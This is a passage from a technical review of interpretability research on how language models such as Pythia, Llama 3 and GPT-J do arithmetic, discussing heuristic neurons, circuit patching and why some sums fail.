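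A missing mechanism is therefore the best explanation for this network's failure, but that doesn't mean transformers in general cannot learn the task. The two successful networks had the same architecture, and Bai and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy. The failure depends on the standard method as well as the network.

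### A dispute about the cause

According to Bai and colleagues, the model fails because a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the sequence, and standard training does not teach the network to connect them. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself.

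To show this, he arranged two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. At every step, the products move diagonally towards a single column and the carries move to the next cell, so each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

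This task is easier than the one Bai and colleagues set in two ways. The grid contains all the digit products at the start, so the network only has to line them up and carry. The network also applies its rule as often as needed, 4,106 times for the longest numbers, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. When Wei trained a transformer on the same grid, it learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the step on longer numbers than it had seen in training.

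Wei's result concerns why the running sum is hard to learn, and is consistent with the finding that the failing network had none. He also points to work by Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% at a fixed length through changes such as reversing the order of the answer digits and training on short problems first. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) returns to four-digit multiplication with small transformers that see no written working. The change mentioned in its title, the use of separators, is much smaller. These results suggest that the architecture can learn the missing computation, and that details of the training and format determine whether a network does.

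### Three-operand problems before and after fine-tuning

Pretrained models are harder to judge than networks trained from random weights because they can already do some arithmetic before fine-tuning. Stolfo and colleagues faced this difficulty in their early experiment with Pythia 2.8B. When they fine-tuned the model on three-operand questions, an effect of the late MLPs emerged.

The questions followed 29 templates, one for each combination of two operations, such as "What is the sum of n₁ and the product of n₂ and n₃?" The training set had 1,000 sets of operands for each template, and the model trained on the full set twice.

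To locate the change, they patched one MLP at a time, as in their two-operand experiments, and calculated its effect as follows:

effect = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

Here r is the correct result of the donor problem, r′ is the correct result of the target problem, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the patch. The effect is large if the patch makes the donor's result more probable and the target's less probable. Stolfo and colleagues added up log(effect + 1) for the MLPs in the second half of the layers at the last position, and divided the sum by the same sum for all MLPs at all positions. As before, they also measured this with pairs of problems that share a result.

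| Pythia 2.8B | Accuracy | Share of late MLPs | Share when the results are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operands, before fine-tuning | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Three operands, before fine-tuning | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Three operands, after fine-tuning | 39.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning probably did not build the late stage from nothing, because the first row shows that the same half of the network already had a large effect on two-operand problems. A three-operand problem requires the model to find an intermediate result and use it in a second operation, so the original model may have lacked only a connection that brings that result to the layers that could use it.

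The last two rows could also reflect a mechanism that training strengthened. The late MLPs' share nearly doubled, while the portion that remained when the results were the same stayed at about half. But before fine-tuning, the last layer was the only one in the late group with a notable effect. Afterwards, the middle-to-late layers had one too. The two percentages may therefore measure different parts of the network.

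The low share before fine-tuning is also hard to interpret because the effect depends only on the probabilities of the two correct results. If the late MLPs had been computing wrong results, copying their output would have made a wrong number more probable but changed the measured effect little, if at all. A small effect therefore means that these layers did little to produce the correct result, though they may still have been active.

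### What an improvement after training can show

Training can increase a set of neurons' logit contribution to an answer in two ways, and accuracy may rise by the same amount with either. It can add a missing mechanism by changing the value vectors of neurons that contributed nothing to the answer, or strengthen an existing one by changing the input weights of neurons that already supported the answer so that they activate more strongly.

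Researchers therefore have to examine the model before fine-tuning. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, for a task that involves no arithmetic. The prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model has to name the object.

Researchers compared Llama 7B, an early model from Meta, with three fine-tuned versions of it. One version, Vicuna, was trained on conversations. The other two, Goat and FLoat, were trained on arithmetic problems, which made them better at a task that involved keeping track of boxes.

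In the original model, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some of its heads find the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position on to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to fetch the object. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of all other heads with averages:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the original 72 heads |
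|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0% or 1%. In the two arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, the original circuit did better than the whole of Llama 7B, so training had improved the heads that were already doing the task. Prakash and colleagues found circuits of 175 heads in each of these models, which included nearly all of the original heads. The heads that training added did the same kinds of work as the original ones.

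To find out which step had improved, researchers copied the outputs of particular heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama 7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama 7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. However, those outputs already contain the object's name, so copying them may simply supply the answer. The heads that pass on the position provide better evidence. Their outputs carry information about where to look, and copying them also raised accuracy substantially, so the original model could use a clearer position signal when it received one.

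This result does not really conflict with the one from Pythia, because the two models started at very different levels. Llama 7B already answered two thirds of the box questions correctly, so it must have had a working mechanism that training could improve. Pythia got fewer than 1% of the three-operand problems right. Prakash and colleagues also left all the MLPs in place when they tested their circuit. That is reasonable for a task that mostly involves moving information, but in arithmetic the late MLPs produce the result, so a study of arithmetic would need to detect changes in them.

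Stolfo and colleagues also compared Llama 7B with Goat, a version of Llama 7B given further arithmetic training, on two-operand problems with single-digit results. The late MLPs' share was 36.1% in Llama 7B and 33.5% in Goat. Llama 7B already got 97.2% of these problems right. This suggests that further arithmetic training need not shift the computation to other layers for problems a model can already solve.

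Another possibility is that fine-tuning mainly changes how existing components connect. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits during fine-tuning on three mathematical tasks. Relative to their initial number, the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did. This would be consistent with Pythia being able to do each operation before fine-tuning but not to pass the result of one to the next.

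Cross-model patching could test that idea on Pythia. An experimenter would run the same three-operand problem through the original and fine-tuned models, and copy into the original only the fine-tuned model's attention outputs that carry the intermediate result. If the original's late MLPs then produced the right answer, they could already do the late computation and only the connection was missing. Otherwise, the late computation itself was probably missing or too weak.

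### A correct sum that comes too late for the check

A connection can also be missing between two mechanisms that both work. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studies models that can add two numbers but accept a wrong total in a worked solution. Each prompt contains a short word problem and a solution such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model has to judge whether the reasoning is valid. In every problem, one-digit numbers add up to a two-digit total.

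The researchers planted errors in some solutions. In one version, only the equation is wrong, so it doesn't match the final statement: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In another, the same wrong number appears in both places. A model gets credit for a problem only if it rejects the flawed solution and accepts a correct one.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
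|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

Guessing at random between "valid" and "invalid" would score 25%. Three of the four models scored lower than this on the repeated error, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B was strongly biased towards "valid". Yet when the prompt stopped at the equals sign, all four models gave the right sum every time.

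Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgement to attention heads in the lower and middle layers that they call consistency heads. These heads attend strongly from a digit in the final statement to the corresponding digit in the equation when the two match. They can therefore detect a mismatch between 16 and 13, but not an error that puts 16 in both places. The heads work normally in this case, but they don't compare either number with the correct sum.

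To confirm that these heads influence the verdict, the researchers copied the attention patterns of a few consistency heads from runs with a single error into runs with the repeated error. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, they used six heads in layers 12 and 13. Accuracy improved in all four models, and randomly chosen heads served as a control. However, the researchers multiplied the copied patterns by a factor between 3.1 and 3.4, which pushed them far beyond their usual range. The experiment therefore shows that the heads can control the verdict, but not how much they contribute at normal strength.

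A linear probe could read the correct sum from the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only in the higher of its 28 layers. Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a head in layer 12 can look back at earlier positions in the text but receives only what the first 11 layers have written there. If the sum is not ready until a much higher layer, the consistency heads cannot use it.

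Bertolazzi and colleagues then added the missing connection. Every total and every planted error lies between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second can be wrong. Qwen 2.5 splits numbers into single digits. After it reads "5 + 8 = 1", its higher layers already contain the correct sum, 13, although the next digit in the prompt is a 6. The researchers added the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit to the residual stream in layer 1 at the second digit. This made the correct sum available before the consistency heads ran.

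Accuracy on the repeated error improved by around 81%, presumably percentage points, since Bertolazzi and colleagues say this effectively closed the gap. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the equation did not fall markedly. Similar bridges worked well in Qwen 2.5 Math and Phi-3 Mini, but the gain in Llama 3.2 3B was modest.

The result suggests that the models have mechanisms for both adding and comparing, and that the failure lies in the order of the layers. But the added vector could also have worked by disturbing the second digit so much that it no longer matched anything, in which case the models would tend to reject every solution. The scoring guards against this by requiring a model to accept the correct solution too, but only if the researchers also added the vector in those runs. A vector from an unrelated sum would be a stricter control. If it produced as many correct rejections,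 the models would not be using the value of the sum.

The probes may also make the sum seem to appear later than it does. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 examples for only one epoch. The residual stream usually grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a probe trained this briefly may detect a signal in the higher layers but miss a smaller one in the lower layers. A probe trained for longer, or one designed for wave-like patterns, might detect the sum in earlier layers.

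Phi-3 Mini was the only model in which the probe had notable success in the middle layers, and it was also the best at detecting the repeated error. This offers some independent support for the explanation that the check fails because the sum comes too late, though with only four models it could be a coincidence.

The order of the layers only partly explains the failure, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B has several layers after layer 22 in which it could compare the computed sum with the written one. The information needed for such a check can be present. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, small classifiers used a model's activations to predict with over 90% accuracy whether its answer was right. These models seem to lack a comparison in the later layers. Larger models may have more room for one after computing the sum, and Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open whether their findings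 extend to larger models.

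## Llama 3: counting and weighing the neurons behind failed sums

Researchers can also study a pretrained model that solves most sums by comparing those sums with the few it gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B in a paper that came out in October 2024 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. They considered whether a sum fails because too few of the model's neurons apply to it, or because enough apply but add too little to the correct answer. These explanations only roughly match the distinction between a missing and a weakly activated mechanism, because either problem can make a neuron add too little.

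The prompts had the form "226 - 68 =", with no worked examples. Both operands lay between 0 and 300, and division ignored the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 counted as 11. The researchers left out sums whose result would not fit in one token. Accuracy varied widely across the four models they studied:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% | 95% |
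| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% | 88% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% | 43% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% | 37% |

The last column appears to count every usable prompt equally, and few multiplication prompts have products small enough to be usable, so multiplication hardly affects that column. Division looks easy for the two weaker models because about half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

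### From a circuit to 200 neurons per layer

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 prompts that the model had solved for each operator. They paired each prompt with a random sum whose result was different, such as 21 + 17, and patched one attention head or MLP at a time. They measured the effect of each patch in the same way as Stolfo and colleagues.

They then kept the important heads and all the MLPs, replaced the other heads with averages, and tested this circuit on 100 new prompts per operator. Faithfulness was 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division. The paper reports an average of 0.96, but these four figures average 0.95. Because the circuit contained every MLP, these scores show that the model needs few heads, but they don't identify which neurons do the arithmetic.

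The exact scores call for some caution, because *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-seeming changes in method often change such scores significantly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, calls faithfulness a "fuzzy" metric. It therefore includes a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit, so that researchers can check which components a method finds or misses. They can't do the same for arithmetic in Llama 3, because nobody has a list of the components in its true circuit.

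Next, the researchers patched individual MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, where the probe had first found the answer. Very few had a large effect. When they kept the 200 strongest neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their averages, the model still gave correct answers with high faithfulness.

So few neurons are enough partly because the others are replaced by their averages. A neuron whose activation is about the same on every sum adds about the same vector every time, so its average preserves that vector. Only neurons whose activations change with the operands have to remain. The other 98.5% may therefore still contribute something that all sums need, but they carry little information about which sum the model is solving.

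Over 16 layers, this gives 3,200 neurons per operator. The sets for two different operators share about 2,240 neurons on average, which is 54% of the neurons that appear in at least one of the two sets. The remaining neurons differ enough that Nikankin and colleagues treated each operator as having a separate circuit at this level.

### What a heuristic neuron does

To see what these neurons respond to, the researchers plotted each one's activation on a grid, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids showed simple shapes, such as a diagonal band for results in a certain range or evenly spaced lines for multiples of a number. They also checked which numbers each neuron's value vector raises most. A few examples show the variety:

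| Layer and neuron | Operator | Activates for | Numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, no. 9208 | Addition | Results from about 240 to 300 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| 29, no. 1647 | Subtraction | Results divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| 30, no. 8806 | Subtraction | Two equal operands | 0 |
| 30, no. 9988 | Multiplication | Numbers divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
| 16, no. 10226 | Addition | Small operands | 922, 169, 322, 258 |

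A direct heuristic, such as the neuron for results divisible by 8, promotes answers that fit its pattern. The neuron in layer 16 is an indirect heuristic. It responds to the size of the operands, but the numbers it promotes have no obvious connection to the result, so it probably supplies a feature that later neurons use.

In a simplified version of 226 − 68, one neuron activates for results from 150 to 180, another for results that end in 8, and a third for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 in that range end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. Together the three neurons identify the answer, although each detects only one property of it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It generalises better than a memorised table of sums, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

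The researchers sorted the neurons by heuristic with an automated test. For each heuristic, the test lists the prompts that fit it, then the same number of prompts on which the neuron activates most strongly. For direct heuristics, it ranks the prompts by the activation multiplied by the logit that the value vector gives the correct result. If the two lists overlap by at least 60%, the neuron is assigned to that heuristic. A neuron can belong to several heuristics. The test classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. The researchers inspected some of the other 9% and found no pattern they could recognise.

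The 60% threshold is less strict for broad heuristics than for narrow ones. About half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that heuristic by about 50%. Each neuron can also pass by matching any one of many heuristics. Those based on remainders alone include 83 for the result and another 83 for an operand. It would help to know what share of unimportant neurons pass the same test. The researchers chose the threshold by judging the errors by hand, and they acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns that are easy for humans to see.

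### Removing heuristic neurons

Two ablation experiments provide stronger evidence that the categories matter. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one heuristic by setting their activations to zero. They measured accuracy on 100 solved prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, then repeated this for every heuristic:

| Average accuracy after removal | Prompts that fit | Prompts that don't fit |
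|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The reported average fall on the prompts that fit is 29 percentage points, from 95%, though the averages for the four operators imply a fall closer to 25. The difference between the columns is more informative than the fall, because removing that many neurons also does some general damage. That difference is 30 points for addition but only 9 for multiplication, the operation Llama 3 8B is worst at.

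The researchers give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons don't activate on every prompt that fits their heuristic, and each sum relies on several heuristics, so the others still support the answer. Other components may also have made up for part of the loss.

The second experiment started from the sum instead of the heuristic. For each prompt the model had solved, the researchers used the operands and the correct result to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. In both Llama 3 8B and 70B, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of random neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The classification can therefore predict which neurons a particular sum needs, which would not be possible if the matches between neurons and heuristics were accidental.

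Both experiments used only sums that the model solves. They show that the model needs these neurons to add correctly, but not what the neurons do when it fails.

### Fifty solved and fifty failed sums

Nikankin and colleagues proposed two hypotheses about the failures. The first is that too few heuristic neurons apply to some sums. The second is that the neurons that do apply contribute too little to the correct answer's logit. A neuron might fail to activate on a sum that fits its pattern. For instance, it might respond to most even first operands but not to the 226 in "226 - 68 =". Or its value vector might give the correct answer a low logit.

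The researchers randomly sampled 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B solved and 50 that it failed. To test the first hypothesis, that the model fails when it has too few heuristic neurons for a prompt, they counted the heuristic neurons whose patterns fit each one. The failed prompts had more of these neurons on average than the solved ones, which did not support the hypothesis.

To test the second hypothesis, Nikankin and colleagues added up what all the heuristic neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer, which is the sum C(r) from the introduction. The total was slightly higher on average for the prompts the model solved. They concluded that the failures are mainly due to poor support for the correct answer, not a lack of heuristics.

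The neurons are present, but their total support for the correct answer is too low. Weak activation would explain this, but so would value vectors that hardly raise the correct answer, which are a small case of a missing mechanism.

### Separating activation from weights

To tell the two faults apart, write a for a neuron's activation and w for what one unit of activation adds to the correct answer's logit. The neuron's contribution is then aw. Its value vector is the same on every sum, but w changes because different sums have different correct answers. If the solved sum has the values a₁ and w₁ and the failed sum has a₂ and w₂, the gap between them splits exactly into two parts:

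a₁w₁ − a₂w₂ = (a₁ − a₂)(w₁ + w₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(a₁ + a₂)/2

The first part comes from the difference in activation and the second from the difference in weights. The table applies this to invented values for one neuron, on a solved sum and two failed ones:

| Invented values | a | w | Contribution | Gap from activation | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved sum | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – | – |
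| Failed sum A | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Failed sum B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

Both failed sums fall short by 1.2. In sum A, the activation part is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and the weight part is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so three quarters of the gap comes from an association that the model never learned well. In sum B, the whole gap comes from activation. Returning the activation to 2.0 would close the gap in sum B, but would raise the contribution in sum A only from 0.8 to 1.0.

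Activation and weight act together, so their shares depend on which one changes first. The formula divides by two to average the results of the two possible orders. From the solved sum to sum A, changing activation first gives shares of 0.4 for activation and 0.8 for weight, while changing weight first gives 0.2 for activation and 1.0 for weight.

For a set of neurons, researchers would calculate both parts for each neuron and add them up. Nikankin and colleagues report only the totals, but they needed the values of a and w to compute them, so the same measurements would allow this split. The split would make most sense for neurons whose heuristic fits both sums. A neuron for results between 240 and 300 should contribute nothing to the answer 158, so its low w there is not a fault.

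Researchers can also rule out differences in weight by comparing sums with the same answer. For example, 226 − 68 and 201 − 43 both give 158, so each neuron has the same w on both. If the model solves one and fails the other, any difference in the heuristic neurons' support for 158 comes from activation, apart from the model's rescaling of the residual stream. If it fails nearly every sum whose answer is 158, the weights are a more likely cause. Naganna and colleagues later held the answer fixed by giving the model the same sum in different prompt formats.

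### How far fifty sums can support the conclusion

Fifty prompts of each kind is a small sample for a difference that Nikankin and colleagues describe as slight, and they report no significance test. If the totals had a standard deviation of 3 logits, for instance, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 3 × √(2/50) = 0.6 logits, so a gap of half a logit could easily be chance.

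The mix of operators could also produce a gap between failed and solved prompts. The accuracies reported for Llama 3 8B imply that divisions make up roughly 57% of its failed prompts but 38% of its solved ones. The paper describes the samples only as random. If they came from all four operators together and division neurons tend to contribute less, the failed prompts would have a lower average total even if low contributions did not cause the failures. Comparing prompts within each operator would avoid this problem.

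The neuron count has a different weakness. It includes every neuron whose heuristic fits the sum, even if that neuron didn't activate. With a threshold of 60%, up to 40% of the prompts that fit a heuristic can fall outside the neuron's strongest responses, so a failed sum might have many matching neurons but few active ones. The count also treats all neurons as equally useful. Ten neurons for results between 150 and 180 would raise the count without helping the model choose between 158 and 168.

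Another limitation is that the researchers chose the 3,200 neurons by their average effect on solved prompts, which can leave out neurons that matter only for particular prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, and identified the 10% of components that mattered most for each prompt. The median share of these components that recurred in at least half of the prompts for the same task was 88.6% for whole attention heads and MLPs, but 3.9% for individual MLP neurons.

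On most of the tasks, removing the few neurons that did recur still hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. This suggests that a model has a small core of neurons that it reuses across prompts, and many others that matter only for particular prompts. The figures do not transfer directly to the Llama 3 study, which kept a smaller share of neurons and ranked them by exact patching. But if a sum fails because a neuron specialised for it is weak or absent, a set chosen by average effect may not include that neuron.

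### Support for the wrong answer

The total contribution also leaves out how much the neurons add to wrong answers. In the simplified version of 226 − 68, suppose the range neuron adds 2 to every result it covers, and the neurons for the last digit and the remainder each add 1 to each result they match. The correct answer, 158, gets 4, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, including 168, get 3.

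If the range neuron activates at half strength, the total for 158 falls from 4 to 3 and the total for 168 falls from 3 to 2, so the model still answers correctly. If the remainder neuron doesn't activate at all, the total for 158 also falls to 3, but the total for 168 stays at 3, and because the two are tied, the model may answer incorrectly.

Heuristic neurons can also favour a wrong answer while working normally. The neuron in layer 31 that responds to results from about 240 to 300 raises the score of 254 more than that of any other number. When the correct answer is 252, the neuron raises the score of 254 slightly more, and other neurons have to offset the difference. If they don't, the model gets the sum wrong through interference, although none of the neurons is unusually weak.

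This might help explain the surprising result that failed sums had more matching neurons. If many of those neurons' patterns also fit a nearby wrong number, extra neurons would raise the scores of both answers and add little to the margin between them. To test this, researchers could use the same activations to subtract each neuron's contribution to the model's answer from its contribution to the correct one.

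### Heuristics during training

Llama 3 has no public series of checkpoints, so Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia 6.9B to study how heuristics develop. They compared the final model, after 143,000 training steps, with earlier checkpoints at intervals of 10,000 steps, going back to step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint that was reasonably good at arithmetic.

The heuristics appeared gradually during training, as a growing share of the final model's heuristic neurons took on their final classification. Earlier checkpoints also contained some heuristic neurons that later disappeared, but the ones that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution to accuracy at each checkpoint.

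The researchers then tested whether a different mechanism had done the arithmetic early in training. At each checkpoint, they took 50 solved prompts per operator and removed 5, 10 or 25 matching neurons per layer. Accuracy dropped much more than when they removed randomly chosen heuristic neurons, and removing 25 per layer left it near zero at every checkpoint. They concluded that the model had relied on heuristics throughout training.

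This is good evidence about the sums that Pythia solved. But it could not reveal a mechanism that was forming and did not yet produce correct answers. The angle algorithm formed this way in the small modular addition network.

Pythia's checkpoints would also be useful for studying failures, because even the final model gets 96% of subtractions wrong. Researchers could pick a sum the model fails at one checkpoint and solves at a later one. Since the sum and its answer stay the same, any change in w would be an association the model learned between the two checkpoints. A change in activation would be harder to interpret, because training also alters the neurons' input weights and the layers before them.

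### A shared representation behind the heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that these models represent a number a as a combination of a straight line and several waves:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one wave traces a helix, so the whole pattern is called a generalised helix. The wave with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit, and the wave with T = 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the patterns for both operands to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the pattern for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that pattern into logits. The procedure resembles the one in the modular addition network.

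To test whether GPT-J uses this pattern, they ran it on a sum with a changed first operand and restored the original operand's activation. This raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, so the helix captures most of the information about the operand that the model needs.

Their account partly agrees with the bag of heuristics. A neuron for results that end in 8 could respond to the wave with T = 10, and a range neuron could respond to the line or to the slowest wave. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves found in earlier work as part of a more complex mechanism.

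The difference matters more for explaining failures. If each heuristic works independently, one neuron can fail without affecting the others. But if many neurons depend on the same representation of a + b, a small error in that representation could weaken several at once and strengthen others that support a neighbouring number. The weights would then contain the needed computation, but the activations would be low because an intermediate value was imprecise.

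Kantamneni and Tegmark also limit their patching experiments to prompts the model answered correctly. In an appendix, they examine whether GPT-J's errors arise when it builds the pattern for a + b or when it reads the answer from that pattern. They could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two operands. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the pattern for a + b had less influence on the answer, possibly because its MLPs have a different design.

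With numbers only up to 99 and instructions in the prompt, GPT-J solved 80.5% of their additions and Pythia 77.2%, compared with the 23% and 30% that Nikankin and colleagues found. The smaller numbers make the sums easier, but the instructions also helped, since "a + b =" alone had given significantly worse results. Instructions don't change the weights, so at least some of the failures without instructions cannot be due to a missing mechanism. The instructions may have raised the right activations or reduced the support for wrong answers.

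### Changing the training or steering the model

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture rather than techniques such as steering. In their view, models learn simple heuristics early, keep reinforcing them, and may overfit to them. They leave open whether regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, would help. They also note that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently, since the methods taught at school depend on separating digits.

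This view is reasonable if the aim is a model that can add any two numbers, since steering cannot turn a limited set of heuristics into a general algorithm. It is less certain to hold for the 5% of short sums that Llama 3 8B gets wrong, because the paper does not report trying to steer the model on them. If most of these failures resemble sum B, restoring the usual activations would repair them. If most resemble sum A, the neuron's activation would have to rise by a factor of 2.5, from 1.6 to 4.0, to match the solved sum. Rai and colleagues allowed a factor of at most 2.0, and such a large increase would also strengthen the neuron's support for wrong answers.

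## Copying activations from a solved version of the same sum

When a model solves a sum in one form but fails it in another, the weights and the correct answer are the same, so any drop in a neuron's contribution to that answer comes from its activation. Naganna and colleagues studied such cases in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote each problem in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem, and set up each version so that the model's next token would be its answer.

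For multiplication, the format made a large difference. The researchers had 2,520 usable products:

| Multiplication accuracy | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The 8B model gets 621 products wrong when they are written in symbols, but 78 when they are written as code. Even if all 78 are among the 621, the model solves at least 543 of the 621, or 87%, as code. Its weights therefore contain some computation that yields the answers to those products.

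Naganna and colleagues wanted to find out whether the model uses different neurons for symbols or activates the same ones differently. They looked for neurons that matter in all three formats and copied those neurons' activations from runs where the model solved the sum into runs where it failed.

### Finding neurons that all three formats use

The researchers searched for important neurons separately in each format, looking only at the last token from layer 16 onwards. They then listed the top neurons per layer for each format and kept those on all three lists. The lists overlapped most, proportionally, when they contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists overlapped less, which suggests that the formats share a small set of important neurons and that each also has some of its own. For addition in the 8B model, the shared set that the researchers classified had 784 neurons, an average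 of 49 per layer.

In the keep-only test, the researchers kept the shared neurons and replaced all other MLP neurons in the late layers with their average activations. With lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the shared neurons preserved nearly all of the correct answer's normalised logit for addition and subtraction. The upper end of that range is puzzling because the method keeps only the best 200 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. In the knockout test, the researchers replaced only the shared neurons with their averages, and faithfulness fell quickly. Replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

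Separate work on a related model also suggests that different tasks share neurons. The post *a geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Individual neurons in the module respond very similarly across four tasks, including some that involve days and months.

But a neuron that matters in every format may not do the same thing in each. When Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons by heuristic, only 30.6% of those in the 8B model kept exactly the same label in all three formats. The share was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. The measure is strict because a neuron can have several labels and presumably has to match on all of them. When the researchers shuffled the labels, about 5% of neurons matched exactly for addition and less than 3% for the other operations, so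 the agreement is well above chance.

On a looser measure, a neuron's labels in two formats overlapped by 0.75 on average, where 1 means identical. But for multiplication, even shuffled labels overlapped by 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the real ones. Many shared neurons also had no label, including 190 of the 784 for addition and 344 of the 768 for division.

A neuron's label depends on which prompts activate it most, so a neuron that activated half as strongly on every symbolic prompt would keep its label. A changed label therefore suggests that the neuron responds to a different pattern, although a neuron close to the 60% threshold could also gain or lose a label through a small shift.

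### Copying the activations into failed runs

For the transfer experiment, the researchers collected problems that the model solved in one format (the donor) but failed in another (the target). They used up to 600 problems per operator and direction. At the last token of the failed run, they replaced only the shared neurons' activations with those from the solved run.

The reported results cover two directions, from code to symbols and from word problems to symbols. In the 8B model, patching about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% of the failures with word problems as donors, but the results with code were more variable. Patching random neurons corrected almost nothing. The two smaller models showed the same broad pattern.

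The lists contained 50 neurons per layer, so the patch changed at most 800 neurons, less than 0.4% of those in the late layers. Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from the activation state of a shared circuit rather than from using a different circuit.

The result shows that most of these failures can be repaired by giving the shared neurons their values from a successful run. In those cases, if strong support for a wrong answer caused the failure, either most of that support must have come from the shared neurons, or the support from the rest of the model must have been too weak to outweigh the copied values.

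However, an "activation state" can be wrong without being weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of neuron P's activation raises the score for 158 by 1 relative to 168, and each unit of neuron Q's activation lowers it by 1. On the solved run, P is at 2 and Q is at 0.5, so 158 leads by 1.5. That lead would shrink to 0.5 if P fell to 1, which is weak activation, or if Q rose to 1.5, which is interference. Copying both neurons' activations from the solved run restores the lead in either case, so it can't show which one occurred.

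The researchers could tell these cases apart by measuring how much the patch changes the neurons' contribution to the correct answer and, separately, to the wrong one. The normalised logit, which they report alongside the recovery rate, cannot separate the two effects because it divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit.

### Whether the donor brings the answer with it

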